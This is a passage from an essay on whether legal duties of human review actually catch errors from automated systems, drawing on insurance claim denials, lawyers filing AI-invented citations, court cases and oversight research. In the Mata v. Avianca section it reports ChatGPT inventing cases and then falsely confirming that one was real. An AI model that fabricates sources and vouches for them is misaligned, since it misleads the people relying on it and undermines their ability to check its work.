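Unlike a high approval rate, a review time of 1.2 seconds shows that a reviewer wasn't careful, because nobody can open and read a medical record that quickly. The doctors can't have caught any error that required reading one. ProPublica's report gives no catch rate, because nobody had established how many of the denials were wrong.

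Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PxDx was a simple sorting tool that matched codes, used no AI and helped pay doctors faster for routine procedures. It also said the review took place after treatment, so it didn't deny anyone care. That is fair, but a denied claim could still leave the patient with a bill. As with MiDAS, reviewers can approve a system's mistakes without checking them even if the system doesn't use AI.

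Patients could appeal, but an internal Cigna estimate that ProPublica saw assumed that only about 5% would. If a tenth of the 300,000 denials were wrong, and those patients appealed no more often than the others, about 28,500 of the 30,000 wrong denials would have stood.

Patients sued Cigna in a California federal court in July 2023, in *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*. In March 2025, the judge dismissed some of their claims and allowed others to go ahead. At that stage, a judge decides only whether the claims could succeed if the allegations are true, so the ruling did not settle whether Cigna's doctors had done the review that the patients' insurance plans promised.

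California's Senate Bill 1120, passed in 2024 and in effect since January 2025, allows only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. That person must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. The law covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", so an insurer can't avoid it by saying that its system isn't AI.

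Signing a batch of denials unread would be very hard to defend under this law. But the law sets no minimum review time, and although it requires insurers to review their software's performance periodically, it doesn't require them to test their doctors. An insurer could therefore know how often its software errs without knowing how many of those errors its doctors catch.

### Lawyers who file invented citations

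If personal liability makes people check AI output, it should make lawyers check it. They are trained to recognise a bad argument and have the authority to change a draft, and a court can punish them for what they sign. An invented citation is also one of the easiest AI errors to catch, because a lawyer can look up the case in a legal database in a minute or two.

The best-known failure is *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York. One of the plaintiff's lawyers, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to research a court filing, and it supplied six cases that didn't exist. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing without checking the citations. Lawyers for Avianca, an airline, couldn't find the cases and told the court. When the judge demanded copies, Schwartz and LoDuca submitted text that ChatGPT had also invented.

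Schwartz had tried to check by asking ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it said yes. The Arup employee made a similar mistake by relying on the fraudsters' own video call to verify their message. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He wrote that using a reliable AI tool was not inherently improper, but that lawyers must ensure their filings are accurate.

The case was widely reported, so lawyers have had plenty of warning. Yet eDiscovery Today's *Human in the Loop Is Not Enough to Ensure Success* put the number of examples at 1,812 in late July 2026. The figure probably comes from researcher Damien Charlotin's database of court decisions, which includes people who represent themselves, so the number of lawyers is smaller.

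We can't tell from the count how often lawyers fail to check, because it includes only errors that somebody caught and nobody knows how many filings people have prepared with AI. The known examples would be 1.8% of 100,000 such filings, but about 0.02% of 10 million. A growing count doesn't prove that fines have failed, because more lawyers now use AI and more judges look for invented cases. Liability clearly doesn't make everyone check, but there might have been many more examples without it.

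Researchers could estimate how often invented citations remain after review by looking up every case cited in a random sample of 1,000 court filings. To calculate the fraction that review catches, they would also need the drafts from before the lawyers reviewed them, which law firms would be reluctant to share.

Liability may also become a weaker reason to check as AI improves. Checking 20 citations at two minutes each costs $200 if the lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour. If the only penalty were a $5,000 fine, checking would be worth the money only if the chance of being caught with an invented case were above 4%. A lawyer also risks losing clients or a licence, so the real threshold is much lower. But if AI invents cases less often, more lawyers may decide that the risk is too small to justify checking.

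Even a successful check does not protect the court if the wrong version is then filed. Hopkins's *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back* describes a Florida case, *JMOR Properties v Artist Alley Townhomes*, in which a lawyer told the appeal court that he had found and removed the fake cases in an AI draft, but the court received the version that still contained them. The lawyer had an obvious interest in giving this account, but this kind of mistake is easy to make. Hopkins recommends tying each approval to a specific version of a document, so that nobody can send a different one unnoticed.

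### Opponents and judges as reviewers

Avianca's lawyers found the invented cases because they had to answer them. In *Arbuckle v Tanner*, another case Hopkins describes, one side filed AI-generated court transcripts that carried a real transcriber's name, registration number and signature. The other side's lawyers obtained an independent transcript, found 39 discrepancies and contacted the transcriber, who had not certified the documents.

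An opposing lawyer has nearly everything that a rushed or bored reviewer lacks: the skill to understand the filing, access to the sources, and a reason to look for errors, since finding one may help her client win. Her employer doesn't have to offer bigger bonuses to keep her looking as errors become rarer, because discrediting the other side is already part of her job.

Judges also have a reason to check citations, but they do so less reliably without an opponent's help. In a Georgia divorce case, *Shahid v. Esaam*, the trial judge signed an order prepared by the husband's lawyer that relied on invented cases. An appeals court threw out the order in 2025, after the wife pointed out that the cases didn't exist.

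Known examples therefore come mostly from disputes where someone had a reason to look for them. Invented citations are more likely to survive in uncontested cases, or where the other side can't afford a lawyer. Most people affected by AI outputs outside court, such as a patient whose doctor signs an AI-drafted note, also have no opponent who would gain by finding a mistake.

### Does a duty to review protect the public?

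Ben Green, an American researcher on technology and government, thinks many oversight rules do more harm than good. His paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies. Green argues that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. He also argues that the promise of oversight makes flawed systems look acceptable, so governments adopt algorithms they would otherwise have to reject or fix, and then blame the reviewers when something goes wrong.

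His first argument is too broad if it covers all review, since transcriptionists removed 91% of the serious errors in dictated medical notes. But the low catch rates elsewhere support him, particularly for reviewers who approve one output after another. The ICO's findings illustrate his second argument, because employers cited a manager's click as the reason the limits on automated decisions didn't apply to them. Johannes Walter, a researcher quoted in the IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, similarly complains that too many people treat human oversight as a "panacea".

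Green proposes that a government agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that its planned oversight works, before the public or its representatives approve the system. This would close the main gap in the European and British rules. It would also be demanding, because an agency would have to test its reviewers on realistic cases with known answers and retest them when the software changed.

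Such a test may be harder to apply to language models. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, argue that human review rests on assumptions that no longer hold when police use general-purpose AI. A face-matching system is either right or wrong about a match, but there is no agreed standard for a good summary of a witness statement. A summary can be misleading even if every sentence in it is true. Relins and Birks recommend that police stop using such models in operations until there is adequate evidence.

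No single accuracy figure can cover everything a language model might write, but researchers have counted errors in discharge notes and translations, which are also open-ended text. A police force could do the same for one task at a time. For example, it could remove a key fact from 50 summaries and see how many officers notice. This test wouldn't detect every kind of misleading summary, but it would be much better evidence than an officer's signature.

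Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, is more concerned with what happens to the reviewer. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares a human operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator becomes a "moral crumple zone" by taking the blame for a failure, even if they had little control over it, which protects the technology and its makers. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where investigators faulted the operators although the information in the control room had been misleading.

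In an article that eDiscovery Today discusses, Jerry Lawson similarly writes that review is sometimes "more like a liability arrangement". How fair the blame is depends on what the reviewer could have done. Schwartz and LoDuca could have looked up six cases in a few minutes, so the judge was right to hold them responsible. A hiring manager with 500 applications and one afternoon has much less opportunity to check, as does a doctor whose employer expects them to sign denials in batches. In those cases, most of the responsibility belongs to whoever set the workload.

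### The case for keeping the duty

A legal duty to review is worth keeping even if the catch rate is low, partly because it lets people contest a decision. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* distinguishes human involvement, which comes before a decision, from human intervention, which comes afterwards at the request of the person affected. Intervention has a big advantage because that person can supply facts the software never had. OQ, for example, could have pointed out a debt that wasn't hers. The right to contest a decision is only useful if people know about it and the reviewer is willing to change the result. The two fathers who appealed to Google found that this willingness was not guaranteed.

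Accountability is another reason to require human review. When a named person has approved a decision, a court can ask what that person read and why they agreed. The New York judge could question LoDuca because his name was on the filing. For this to be fair, the organisation must also be answerable. California's law places the duty on the insurer, and the AI Act divides responsibility between the provider and the deployer.

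The strongest reason for human review is that somebody must be able to stop a system that goes badly wrong. The physicians who judged heart sounds made more mistakes than a working AI but prevented more than half of the errors when it failed completely. Under Article 26, a deployer that has reason to think a high-risk system endangers people's health, safety or rights must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities. A deployer can do this without catching each error as it happens, provided somebody notices the pattern.

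Keeping the duty also takes time that organisations tend to overlook. Hopkins gives the example of a tool that saves ten minutes of drafting but leaves an experienced employee with fifteen minutes of checking. That may still be a sensible trade, but the organisation should make it knowingly. If it plans only for the ten minutes saved, the employee will probably have to skip some of the checks.
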